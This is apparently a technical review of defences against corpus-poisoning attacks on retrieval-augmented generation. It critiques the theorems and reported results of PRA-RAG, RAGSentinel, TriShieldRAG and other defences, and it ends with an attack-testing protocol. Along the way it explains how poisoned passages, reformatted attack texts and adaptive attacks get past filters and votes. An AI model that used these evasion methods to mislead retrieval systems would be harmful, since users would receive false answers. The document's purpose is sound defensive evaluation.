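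The defence requires the clean subsets to outnumber the rest. A subset is clean only if all its passages are, so with K passages, f of them poisoned, and subsets of size n, the condition is

$$\binom{K-f}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

With K = 8 and n = 3, one poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 subsets clean, but two leave only 20. PRA-RAG therefore tolerates one poisoned passage in eight, whereas a plain vote tolerates three if all the clean passages agree:

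| Passages retrieved | Subset size | Largest f, PRA-RAG | Largest f, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

For long lists, the share of clean subsets approaches (1 − f/K)ⁿ, so more than half are clean only if f/K stays below 1 − 2^(−1/n), which is about 21% for subsets of three and 13% for subsets of five.

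### Does a majority of clean subsets keep the poison out?

Tan and colleagues give two answers on whether clean and poisoned passages must be geometrically separable. In describing the attacker, they write that they "do not assume strict geometric separability" and that the majority condition is enough even when the embeddings are very close. In their appendix, however, they assume that most clean subsets lie inside some ball and that every subset with a poisoned passage lies outside it by a margin. They concede there that without this margin, no method based on geometry can guarantee a clean choice.

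The appendix is right. If the poisoned passage is a copy of an honest one with a different year, the subsets that include it lie about as close to the others as clean subsets do. These poisoned subsets make up 21 of the 56, so PRA-RAG would pick one 37.5% of the time if it chose at random. It would pick one more often if the poisoned passage were nearer the centre than the honest ones.

What the majority condition does support is a limit on how far an attack can turn the chosen vector. Suppose the attacker replaces one passage in eight, which changes 21 subsets. Around the subset chosen before the attack, the certification program draws a ball of radius R that holds 50 of the 56. Even if all 21 changed subsets leave this ball, 29 remain, which is more than half. After the attack, PRA-RAG chooses a new subset whose ball also holds more than half, so the two balls have at least one subset in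 common. The angle between their centres is then at most the sum of their radii. Because PRA-RAG considers only existing subsets as centres, the new ball may be up to twice as large as necessary, and the bound becomes

$$R + 2R = 3R.$$

No two directions are more than 180 degrees apart, so once R reaches 60 degrees the bound excludes nothing.

The published bounds are below that point but still very loose. With Mistral 7B on MS-MARCO, the bound averaged 1.37 under the PoisonedRAG attack, or about 78 degrees, since the formula measures angles in radians. For Vicuna 7B, the averages under attack ranged from 99 to 134 degrees. On the real passages in Patil's test, a false figure turned the embedding by less than two degrees on average and about four at most, so a bound of 78 degrees cannot show that the answer is unchanged.

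The bound is also weakest against the crudest attacks. When the program runs on results that already include a poisoned passage, only 35 subsets are clean, so a ball containing 50 subsets must include at least 15 poisoned ones. The more the poisoned passage stands out, the larger the ball has to be. With Mistral on MS-MARCO, the bound averaged 52 degrees without an attack.

### What PRA-RAG achieved in tests

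Tan and colleagues highlight 71% accuracy and 1% attack success on MS-MARCO with 20% of passages poisoned, which they round down to one passage in eight. Their detailed results do not include that exact pair of figures. Against PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, accuracy ranged from 59% to 75% across six models, and attack success from 0% to 3%.

PRA-RAG's low attack success rate is impressive, but it is less clear that it gives more correct answers than simple voting. With Mistral 7B under attack, PRA-RAG answered 63% of the questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 1%. RobustRAG's keyword method answered 66% correctly, with 12% attack success, and the undefended system answered 33% correctly, with 18% attack success. Without an attack, PRA-RAG reduced Vicuna 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 67% to 53%. Small differences in these tests mean little, since two tables list Mistral's clean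 accuracy on HotpotQA as 38% and 49% for what should be the same setting.

Some of the protection comes from averaging the embeddings rather than from choosing a clean subset. The attack succeeded on 2% to 13% of questions when the model read the chosen passages as ordinary text, but on only 0% to 3% when the model received the average of their embeddings. An average of three embeddings may be too blurred to convey any particular false claim. The model may then be answering partly from memory, which a builder could check by running it without passages.

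The defence also worked where its theory does not apply. With four poisoned passages in twenty, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of questions, although fewer than half of the subsets of three and only 28% of the subsets of five were clean. This is probably because the poisoned passages were easy to distinguish from clean ones. When Tan and colleagues plotted the subsets for two models, those with poisoned passages were visibly separate from the clean ones. None of the attacks they tried was designed to imitate the embeddings of clean passages.

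The method also doesn't save much time. It took about six seconds per question with Mistral and eight passages, and 18 to 25 seconds with twelve. Sampling 200 subsets instead of checking them all cut the time for twelve passages to about 12 seconds. RobustRAG took 26 to 27 seconds in the same comparison, but Quan and colleagues measured it at under four seconds, so the ranking may depend heavily on how each group set up the methods.

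### RAGSentinel: how each passage shifts a model's state

Quan and colleagues tried to get around the topic problem with their own defence, RAGSentinel. Instead of comparing the passages' ordinary embeddings, it measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model, the encoder, as that model reads the question:

1. The encoder reads the question alone, and then the question together with each passage. The difference between the two internal states is that passage's shift.
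2. The program keeps only the coordinates that respond most strongly to the passages, and shortens unusually long shifts.
3. It subtracts the average of all the shifts from each one, to remove what the passages have in common, such as their topic. The remainder is the passage's residual.
4. It finds the geometric median of the residuals. Each passage gets a distance score based on its angle to that median and to its nearest neighbours, of which there are four when k is 10.
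5. It finds the radius that covers the closest half of the passages, enlarges it by a factor between one and two, and drops every passage beyond it. The answering model then reads the closest of the remaining passages, at most five out of ten, in a single prompt.

The encoder's prompt ends with "Answer:", so passages that support the same answer may push its state in the same direction. That would make the method more like a vote than comparing ordinary embeddings is. But the default encoder, BGE-M3, is a search model trained to match questions with documents, not to answer questions.

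Topic still seems to have a strong influence. In one worked example, the question is which station broadcast a television episode called "Marry Me a Little, Marry Me a Little More". The passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love, and it ranked above every passage that named the right answer, NBC.

### A theorem that centring undermines

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every poisoned passage and keeps half of the retrieved ones, rounded up, under three assumptions:

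- Fewer than half of the passages are poisoned.
- The clean residuals lie close together and point in similar directions, and their average is at least some distance r₀ from zero.
- Every poisoned residual points in a clearly different direction from every clean one.

The theorem also assumes that the gap between clean and poisoned residuals is large compared with the spread of the clean ones, which is much of what a defender would want proved. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false passage will satisfy this assumption, and say that it describes the conditions under which the filter should succeed.

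The assumption that the average of the clean residuals is at least r₀ from zero fails when nobody is attacking. Subtracting the average shift from every passage makes the residuals add up to zero, and without an attack they are all clean, so their average is exactly zero. The filter then has no poison to remove, but it still ranks passages by their angle to a median whose direction may mean very little.

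With one poisoned passage in ten, the nine clean residuals must add up to the opposite of the poisoned residual, z. Their average is therefore

$$\mu = -\frac{z}{9}.$$

The supposed consensus is just the direction away from the poisoned passage, and it is only a ninth as long as the poisoned residual. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two clean residuals. The theorem needs the length of μ to exceed kΔ/(k − 2f), which is 1.25Δ here, so

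$$\Delta < \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{9 \times 1.25} \approx 0.09\,\lVert z\rVert.$$

The distance between any two of the nine clean passages would have to be at most 9% of the poisoned residual's length. The theorem's final condition, on the gap between scores, is stricter. If the angle to the median gets about 80% of the weight in the score, as it does in the worked examples, the limit falls to roughly 2%. Clean passages that cover different aspects of a subject are unlikely to be that similar.

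The experiments support this doubt. Quan and colleagues tried a version that subtracts the average of only the clean passages, which a real defender could not calculate. The clean average in that version is always zero, so the theorem never applies. The filter still limited the attack to 5% of questions, compared with 6% for the normal version, so something other than the theorem's condition must make it work.

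In another worked example, about the age for withdrawing money from a US retirement account, a poisoned passage scored 1.84 while two clean ones scored 1.92 and 1.95. This violates the theorem's condition that every clean passage score closer than every poisoned one. The filter still removed both poisoned passages, but it also removed the two clean ones, which listed questions without answering them. Some printed scores are as high as 3.96, though the published formula cannot give more than 2, so a builder may not be able to reproduce the filter from the paper alone.

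### RAGSentinel's results, with and without attacks

With one PoisonedRAG passage in ten, the attack succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions across three models and three question sets, compared with 32% to 61% without a defence. RobustRAG sometimes answered more questions correctly than RAGSentinel. With Mistral 7B on MS-MARCO, for example, RobustRAG answered 87% correctly and RAGSentinel 77%. On HotpotQA, where a question may need several passages, RAGSentinel did better with the same model, answering 63% correctly compared with 57% for RobustRAG.

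Protection declined steadily as the number of poisoned passages grew. The averages over the three question sets were:

| Poisoned passages in ten | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 44% | 36% |

With five poisoned passages, which break the honest-majority assumption, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%, and the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. Three or four poisoned passages satisfy the assumption but still did serious damage, so "fewer than half" is not a safe working limit.

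Quan and colleagues also tested three adaptive attacks. In each, the attacker wrote 50 PoisonedRAG passages for a question, ran a copy of the filter's early steps and planted the passage most likely to get through. In the first attack, the attacker looked for a passage close to the consensus direction. In the second, they looked for one whose shift was just small enough that the filter wouldn't shorten it, and in the third, for one with little effect on the coordinates that the filter examines. The attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions.

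The attacker officially did not know the defender's encoder but guessed BGE-M3, the defender's default, which made the test demanding. The test was otherwise mild, because the attacker planted only one passage, chosen from a fixed pool of blunt false statements and not improved further. Nobody tried changing a single fact in an honest passage, as Patil's measurements suggest.

The filter also has a cost when there is no attack. The table gives accuracy without and with RAGSentinel:

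| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% → 69% | 73% → 68% | 82% → 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 71% | 76% → 61% | 86% → 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% → 63% | 71% → 69% | 77% → 74% |

A likely cause is that the answering model never receives more than five of the ten passages, even when nothing looks suspicious. The method is quick, though, taking about one second per question, roughly a third of RobustRAG's time on the same machines.

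### Use a median when the answers are measurements

Medians and trimmed means suit questions whose answers are quantities that honest sources report slightly differently, such as a length, a temperature or a market price. The system should extract the number from each passage separately, then take the median of the numbers. This works because the distance between two numbers measures how much the answers differ. For example, 215 metres is closer to 216 than to 300.

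Suppose a user asks how long the Arden bridge is. Seven clean passages give 214, 214, 215, 215 and 216 metres, 705 feet, and 380 metres, which includes the approach roads. Three poisoned passages each give 300 metres. After the system converts 705 feet to 214.9 metres, the median of the ten values is 215.5 metres. Without the attack it would be 215, so the attacker moved it by half a metre.

If the program forgets to convert the feet, it reads the length as 705 metres. Five of the ten values are then too high, and the median jumps to 258. Honest values that describe something else, or that the program misreads, use up the same tolerance as poisoned ones. If e of the k values are wrong for such reasons, the median is sure to stay within the range of the correct values only while

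$$f + e < \frac{k}{2}.$$

The extraction step therefore has to record the unit and exactly what each number measures.

Patil's own defence, RAGShield, does this for government figures. It uses fixed text patterns to find dollar amounts and percentages, links each one to what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single filer, and compares it with the figures other sources give for the same thing. It then accepts the figure with the most trusted support, which is a weighted vote rather than a median. A vote suits official figures because an answer off by one dollar is still wrong. If all sources have equal weight and the honest ones are correct, the accepted figure is right as long as fewer than half the sources are compromised.

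RAGShield caught all 430 falsified figures in a test on real tax publications. But Patil made them only from the 86 figures that appeared in at least two places. The other 113 of the collection's 199 different figures had no second occurrence to compare against. The same limitation explains much of why RAGShield stopped all of 100 attacks and a reimplementation of RobustRAG stopped only 12. RAGShield could check figures against a register filled from three simulated sources, while RobustRAG had only the retrieved passages, which seldom included two about the same figure.

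Extraction is also the easiest part to attack. Three of the seven tricks Patil tried got past the text patterns: writing the number in words, writing $15.5K, and giving the figure as a percentage of last year's. Patil argues that such formats also make it harder for the answering model to repeat the false figure. But the only test of the complete system used eight questions and a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a stronger model would easily read "fifteen thousand five hundred dollars". A builder can avoid this mismatch between what the patterns catch and what the model can read by having the answering model extract the number from each passage in a separate call. This gives up the efficiency that made embeddings attractive, but the median then covers the figures the model would have read.

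## Find where the defence breaks

Published attack success rates against RobustRAG, the best-known voting defence, range from about 3% to 80%. The lowest figure comes from Quan and colleagues' tests with one poisoned passage in ten. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, RAGDefender, reports rates of 73%, 79% and 80% as it varies the share of poisoned passages. These results can all be correct, because the rate depends on f, the attack, the model and how many clean passages answer the question. A builder therefore needs results for every f from 0 to k, and against an attacker who knows the defence.

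### What a certificate adds to an attack test

A certificate covers every text an attacker could write, while an attack test covers only the texts someone tried. For the same system, questions and f,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \leq \text{worst-case accuracy} \leq \text{accuracy in any attack test}.$$

A better proof can raise the left-hand figure, and a better attack can lower the right-hand one. If the two are far apart, as they were for RobustRAG, nobody knows how well the system would do against the best possible attack. A measured attack success rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

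A certificate also applies only to the decision it was proved for. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees for majority voting cover a single decision, whereas a retriever returns several passages. A guarantee for voting on answers therefore does not carry over to voting on which passages to retrieve.

The results at f = 0 show how much the defence reduces performance when there is no attack. At f = k every passage is poisoned, so a low attack success rate there suggests that the attack is weak or that the model ignores the passages. The values in between also need testing because attack success does not always rise with f. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested RAGDefender, which looks for passages that resemble one another. With five passages per HotpotQA question, the attack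 succeeded 70% of the time with one poisoned passage and 32% with two. A single poisoned passage has no similar poisoned passage for the filter to match it with, so a test that started at two would have missed the case where the defence was weakest.

### TriShieldRAG and a change of formatting

*TriShieldRAG*, a study from July 2026, shows how much can depend on the choice of attack. Its defence has three layers:

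1. A filter examines each document separately for repetitive wording and other signs of planted text.
2. A trust score combines the document's source label, the words it shares with the other retrieved passages, and its relevance. The system drops passages with low scores.
3. Three language models answer from the remaining passages, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If they all disagree, it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds one more vote.

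The researchers used 100 questions from Natural Questions and the five texts per question that the *PoisonedRAG* researchers had released. The system retrieved five passages from the full collection. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the poisoned texts and repeated the test. They did the same with HotpotQA. Attack success was:

| Questions and attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
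|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original texts | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, new formatting | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original texts | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, new formatting | 86% | 85% |

The first filter had provided almost all of the protection. Every original text scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the filter blocks, and with the new formatting all 500 passed. The attacker needed no new false claims and no access to the retriever.

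The new formatting also lowered the attack's success rate against the undefended system on Natural Questions, from 79% to 56%. The rate with the defence was 62%, which suggests that the defence did slight harm. Comparing 62% with the original 79% would wrongly credit the defence with a 17-point improvement. The harm is less certain than the lack of protection, which appeared on both question sets. The results varied little between trials, but every trial used the same 100 questions, so the gap might differ on others.

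### Attack success at each share

To test the other two layers, the researchers let the poisoned texts past the first filter and chose how many of the five passages were poisoned. They ran 100 Natural Questions queries at each share. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts:

| Poisoned share | Attack success | 95% interval | Average agreement among the three models |
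|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1–7% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 13% | 8–21% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 42% | 33–52% | 0.90 |
| 60% | 60% | 50–69% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 81% | 72–87% | 0.84 |
| 100% | 99% | 95–100% | 0.96 |

With no poisoned passages, the models still gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time through their own errors. At 40% poisoned, clean passages outnumbered poisoned ones by three to two, but the attack succeeded on 42 of the 100 questions. There is no sudden failure at one half, and a test at 20% alone would have given little warning of the result at 40%.

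### Why word overlap favoured the attacker

The trust score includes a consistency score, the fraction of a passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. The researchers had expected clean passages to score higher on consistency as long as they were in the majority. In their measurements, poisoned texts began to score higher when their share of the passages reached 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS-MARCO. With five passages, two poisoned texts are therefore enough on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

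The prediction of 0.5 was based on the number of documents, but the score is calculated from their words. A language model wrote all the poisoned texts for a question to support the same false claim, so they share much of their wording, while clean passages by different authors usually share less. Two poisoned texts can therefore support each other more strongly than three clean passages do.

The researchers then tried to predict the limit. Let σₚ be the average overlap among poisoned texts and σ_c the average among clean ones. If poisoned texts make up a share ρ of the results, each kind gets support from its own side roughly in proportion to ρσₚ and (1 − ρ)σ_c. These are equal when

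$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sigma_p+\sigma_c}.$$

With the measured overlaps, the formula gives 0.46, 0.42 and 0.51 for the three collections, so it is far off for the first two. Before measuring MS-MARCO, the researchers also wrongly predicted a limit below 0.21 using the formula, because they expected web pages to vary most in their wording. The passages were short and full of stock phrases, so clean ones supported one another more than in the other two collections.

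The formula probably failed because poisoned and clean passages discuss the same question and so share words, which the score counts but the formula ignores. The researchers withdrew the formula and concluded that builders must measure the limit on each collection. On Natural Questions, the measured limit was 0.209 for one half of the question set and 0.219 for the other, so the measurement seems fairly stable.

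### Three models that read the same passages

The researchers chose Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama 3.2 model for the panel, in the hope that models from different companies would make different mistakes. But all three read the same passages in one prompt, so one persuasive passage could mislead them all. Agreement was highest, at 0.96, when every passage was poisoned, because the passages were then perfectly consistent. In that case, 99% of the answers were the attacker's.

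On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two weaker models outvoted it. This may explain some of the harm on Natural Questions, since the undefended system used only one model. The paper attributes the harm to the second retrieval, which it says discarded clean passages with low trust scores. The counts from the test by poisoned share do not fit that account well. The second retrieval discarded a clean passage on 11 questions when nothing was poisoned, on six at a share of 20%, on one at 40%, and on none above that. The counts do show that the defence discarded clean passages even without an attack, because the models worded the same fact differently and the system treated this as disagreement.

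Methods that isolate passages would behave differently when the poisoned share is low. One poisoned passage in five could change one vote out of five, instead of influencing every model on the panel. At 100%, isolation would fail in the same way, because all five passages would give the same false answer. *TriShieldRAG* calls isolation the sounder design but did not test it, so the table above does not show how an isolated vote would perform at 20% or 40%.

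### A benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did test RobustRAG alongside other defences. They used 100 questions for each type of attack, with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages. Some results on Natural Questions were:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds | Correct answers under PoisonedRAG |
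|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 27% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 60% | 89% | 27% |
| Astute RAG | 58% | 69% | 39% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 68% |

This TrustRAG, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' committee system of the same name, groups similar passages to find suspicious ones. It then has the language model judge the evidence, drawing on its own knowledge.

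The retrieval scores imply that nearly all five retrieved passages were poisoned, so no rule that relied only on the passages could have reliably recovered the right answer. RobustRAG's 31% is therefore not evidence against its bound, which assumes far fewer poisoned passages. Much of TrustRAG's 68% accuracy probably comes from the model's memory, so TrustRAG would probably give less protection when the documents contain facts the model never learned, such as company records.

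The benchmark includes an attack called Phantom, which tries to make the system refuse to answer, but the retriever never returned its planted texts. The results on those questions therefore show how much the defences reduce accuracy when no poisoned text is retrieved. The undefended system was right 99% of the time, compared with 84% for RobustRAG and 82% for TrustRAG. The benchmark counts refusals as successes for this attack, so RobustRAG appears to have a 14% attack success rate, although it declined to answer without seeing any planted text.

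The collection mattered as much as the defence. Adding many more correct texts to the Natural Questions collection cut PoisonedRAG's success against the undefended system from 62% to 3%, and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 20%. For most questions, only one of the five texts retrieved from the original collection was correct.

### When a hedged answer counts as a success

The definition of success can change which system looks safest. In Korn's CorruptRAG test, all four designs used GPT-5-mini. The table covers all 921 questions, while the figures quoted earlier covered only those that each system answered correctly without an attack:

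| Design | Correct without attack | Attack success | Incorrect answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages in one prompt | 92.0% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 10.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| Program that works through whole articles | 91.5% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 1.5% |
| One agent per passage, then a debate | 56.6% | 51.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% |

The last three columns describe the system under attack. A hedged answer presents both the right answer and the attacker's without choosing. Nearly all the successful attacks on the debate system must have produced hedged answers, because it gave only 14 incorrect answers in 921. It had the second-highest attack success rate but gave by far the fewest wrong answers. It was also the least useful design, since it failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions even without an attack. Korn warns that this version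 differs from the original MADAM-RAG, so the results may underrate the original.

The debate results also bear on isolation, because each agent first reads its passage alone. When the retriever returned the poisoned document, CorruptRAG's persuasive wording gave the attacker no measurable advantage over an ordinary false passage (−1.8 points, 95% interval −7.2 to 3.8). With all ten passages in one prompt, the persuasive wording added 32 points. Reading passages separately seems to remove the advantage of persuasive wording, though isolation was only partial because the agents later saw one another's answers.

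### Isolation inside the model

Dekel and colleagues' own defence keeps the passages in a single prompt but blocks attention between them. Attention is the mechanism that normally lets a language model process each word in the context of all the earlier ones, so blocking it prevents a poisoned passage from changing how the model processes a clean one. The model still uses all the passages when it writes the answer, and nothing limits each passage to one vote.

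With Llama 8B, ten passages and Natural Questions, attack success was:

| Poisoned passages in ten | Normal attention | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 24% |
| 3 | 55% | 43% |

The benefit shrank from 26 points to 12 as f rose from one to three. Accuracy under attack rose only from 35% to 37% with one poisoned passage and did not change with three, so the model often replaced the attacker's answer with a different wrong one. The method also lowered accuracy without an attack until the researchers gave the model some extra training. It still outperformed normal attention when the attacker could see the clean passages or revise the text after seeing the system's reply. But it requires control of the model's internals, so it can't be used with models offered only through an API.

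### Attacks on voting and on similarity filters

One planted document can still defeat isolated voting. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their attack against a RobustRAG-type defence, using 100 questions from each of three datasets. The attack succeeded on 43% of questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS-MARCO.

The bound that lets five passages withstand two poisoned ones assumes that every clean passage gives the right answer, so these figures need not contradict it. If only one of the five gives the right answer, as the benchmark found for most Natural Questions queries, a single poisoned passage forces a tie. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the defence's accuracy without an attack, so nobody can tell how many of their successful attacks were on questions with too little clean support. A builder can check for this problem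 by recording the answer each passage gives to each question.

Defences that look for similar texts have a harder time when the poisoned passages differ in style. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested coordinated sets of such passages in *Divide and Doubt* against eight defences, including RobustRAG's keyword method and ReliabilityRAG. Their attack matched or beat earlier ones in most settings, with the largest gains against defences that group similar passages or look for conflicts. The attack used no feedback from the defences, so an attacker who could test each draft against a copy of the system might do better.

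GuardRAG, the defence that Jiao and colleagues propose, retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes the most suspicious group of similar passages. With five planted texts per question, it removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned passages and at most 10% of the clean ones, and attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0% to 13% of the time. But it removes only groups of three or more, so it is not designed to stop one or two poisoned passages, and tests with five planted texts cannot show this weakness.

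Some papers count successes loosely. Jiao and colleagues' 13% includes any reply that contains the attacker's answer, even if it also contains the right one. GPT-5 gave the right answer 99% of the time in that test, so at least 12% of its replies must have contained both. *Divide and Doubt* excludes such replies from its count.

Adapting an attack to a defence can weaken it in other ways. The vague answers that Shen and colleagues tried against ReliabilityRAG passed the contradiction filter more often but did less harm, and the reformatted texts in *TriShieldRAG* were weaker against an undefended system. A tester should therefore run both the original and the adapted attacks and report the worst result at each f.

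Newer models change the results too. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents that do security work and found that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some poisoned claims that Opus 4 had accepted, though other poisoned claims still succeeded. When an attack failed, the model had often read the poisoned text and rejected it, so a failed attack does not prove that the retriever kept the text out. A builder who changes the model needs to repeat the tests, because both the defended and the undefended system may have improved.

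### A test protocol

1. Start from the questions used to measure the margin, and make sure there are at least a few hundred. Set some aside for the final test.
2. Run three systems on the same questions: the defended one, the same model with all the passages in one prompt, and the same model with no passages. The last run shows how much the model answers from memory.
3. Sweep f from 0 to k by placing poisoned passages directly in the results, at both high and low ranks. This shows what each f would do, while the planting test used to estimate f helps to show which values an attacker can reach.
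4. Let the poisoned passages support the most common honest error on some runs and an invented answer on others.
5. Give the full design of the defence to someone who did not build it, along with a copy to practise on and a fixed amount of time. Record what that person could see and how many attempts they made.
6. Sort every reply into one of five groups: right, the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, both answers, or no answer. Report all five at every f, and also how many clean passages the defence removed.
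7. Record what each layer did on every question. In *TriShieldRAG*, such a record revealed that one filter accounted for nearly the whole result. Then repeat the test with each layer switched off in turn.

The fourth step matters because invented answers start with no votes. In the Arden bridge example, where the right answer is 1932 and two clean passages give 1923, a plain vote gives these results:

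| Poisoned passages in ten | They say 1923, an honest error | They say 1940, an invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1932 wins by 5 to 4 | 1932 wins by 5 to 2 |
| 3 | 1923 wins by 5 to 4 | 1932 wins by 4 to 3 |
| 4 | 1923 wins by 5 to 4 | Tie at 4 each |

A tester who used only 1940 would conclude that the vote tolerates three poisoned passages, but it tolerates only two. For a plain vote, the recount used to measure the margin is enough to find the breaking point, without any poisoned text. Testing keyword filters and contradiction graphs requires real attack texts, because the wording can affect which passages they keep.

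The test should also use the real system's search settings. At its fastest setting, the index in *TriShieldRAG* missed 28% of the passages that an exhaustive search would have put in the top five. If the index misses clean passages, the right answer's lead can shrink before any attack.

### How many questions are enough

If an attack succeeds on 13 of 100 questions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 21%. If it succeeds on none of the 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 questions without a success. Even then, the result applies only to that attack and to similar questions.

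Very small tests can mislead. In a pilot with ten questions, *TriShieldRAG* measured 50% attack success without a defence and 60% with one. A second run on identical inputs gave 40% and 70%. Repeated runs reveal this randomness in the models, but only testing more questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

A tester who runs two systems on the same questions should compare the results question by question. Suppose a defence stops the attack on ten questions out of 100 but causes it to succeed on four others. The net gain is six percentage points, but if the defence made no difference, 14 changed results would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. The tester would need more questions before claiming an improvement.

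### Signs of failure and their likely causes

| What the test shows | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One attack almost never succeeds, but a slightly changed version does | A filter recognises a habit of the test attack | Switch that filter off and repeat the test |
| Attack success falls as f rises | The defence looks for groups of similar passages | Test one and two poisoned passages |
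| One poisoned passage often wins a vote | Too few clean passages answer the question | Count the separate answers for each question |
| Models agree strongly on wrong answers | They read the same passages, or the passages share a source | Have each model read one passage at a time, and trace the sources |
| Many replies give no answer at f = 0 | The threshold is too high, or the system mistakes different wording for disagreement | Read the separate answers and adjust how the system compares them |
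| Attack success falls, but accuracy does not rise | The system gives other wrong answers, or none | Report all five groups of replies |
| Attack success is low even at f = k | The attack is weak, or the model answers from memory | Run the attack without a defence, and the model without passages |

After a repair, the builder should rerun the whole sweep on the questions set aside at the start, using a new adaptive attack. A defence adjusted until it passes the old tests may work only against the attacks in those tests.
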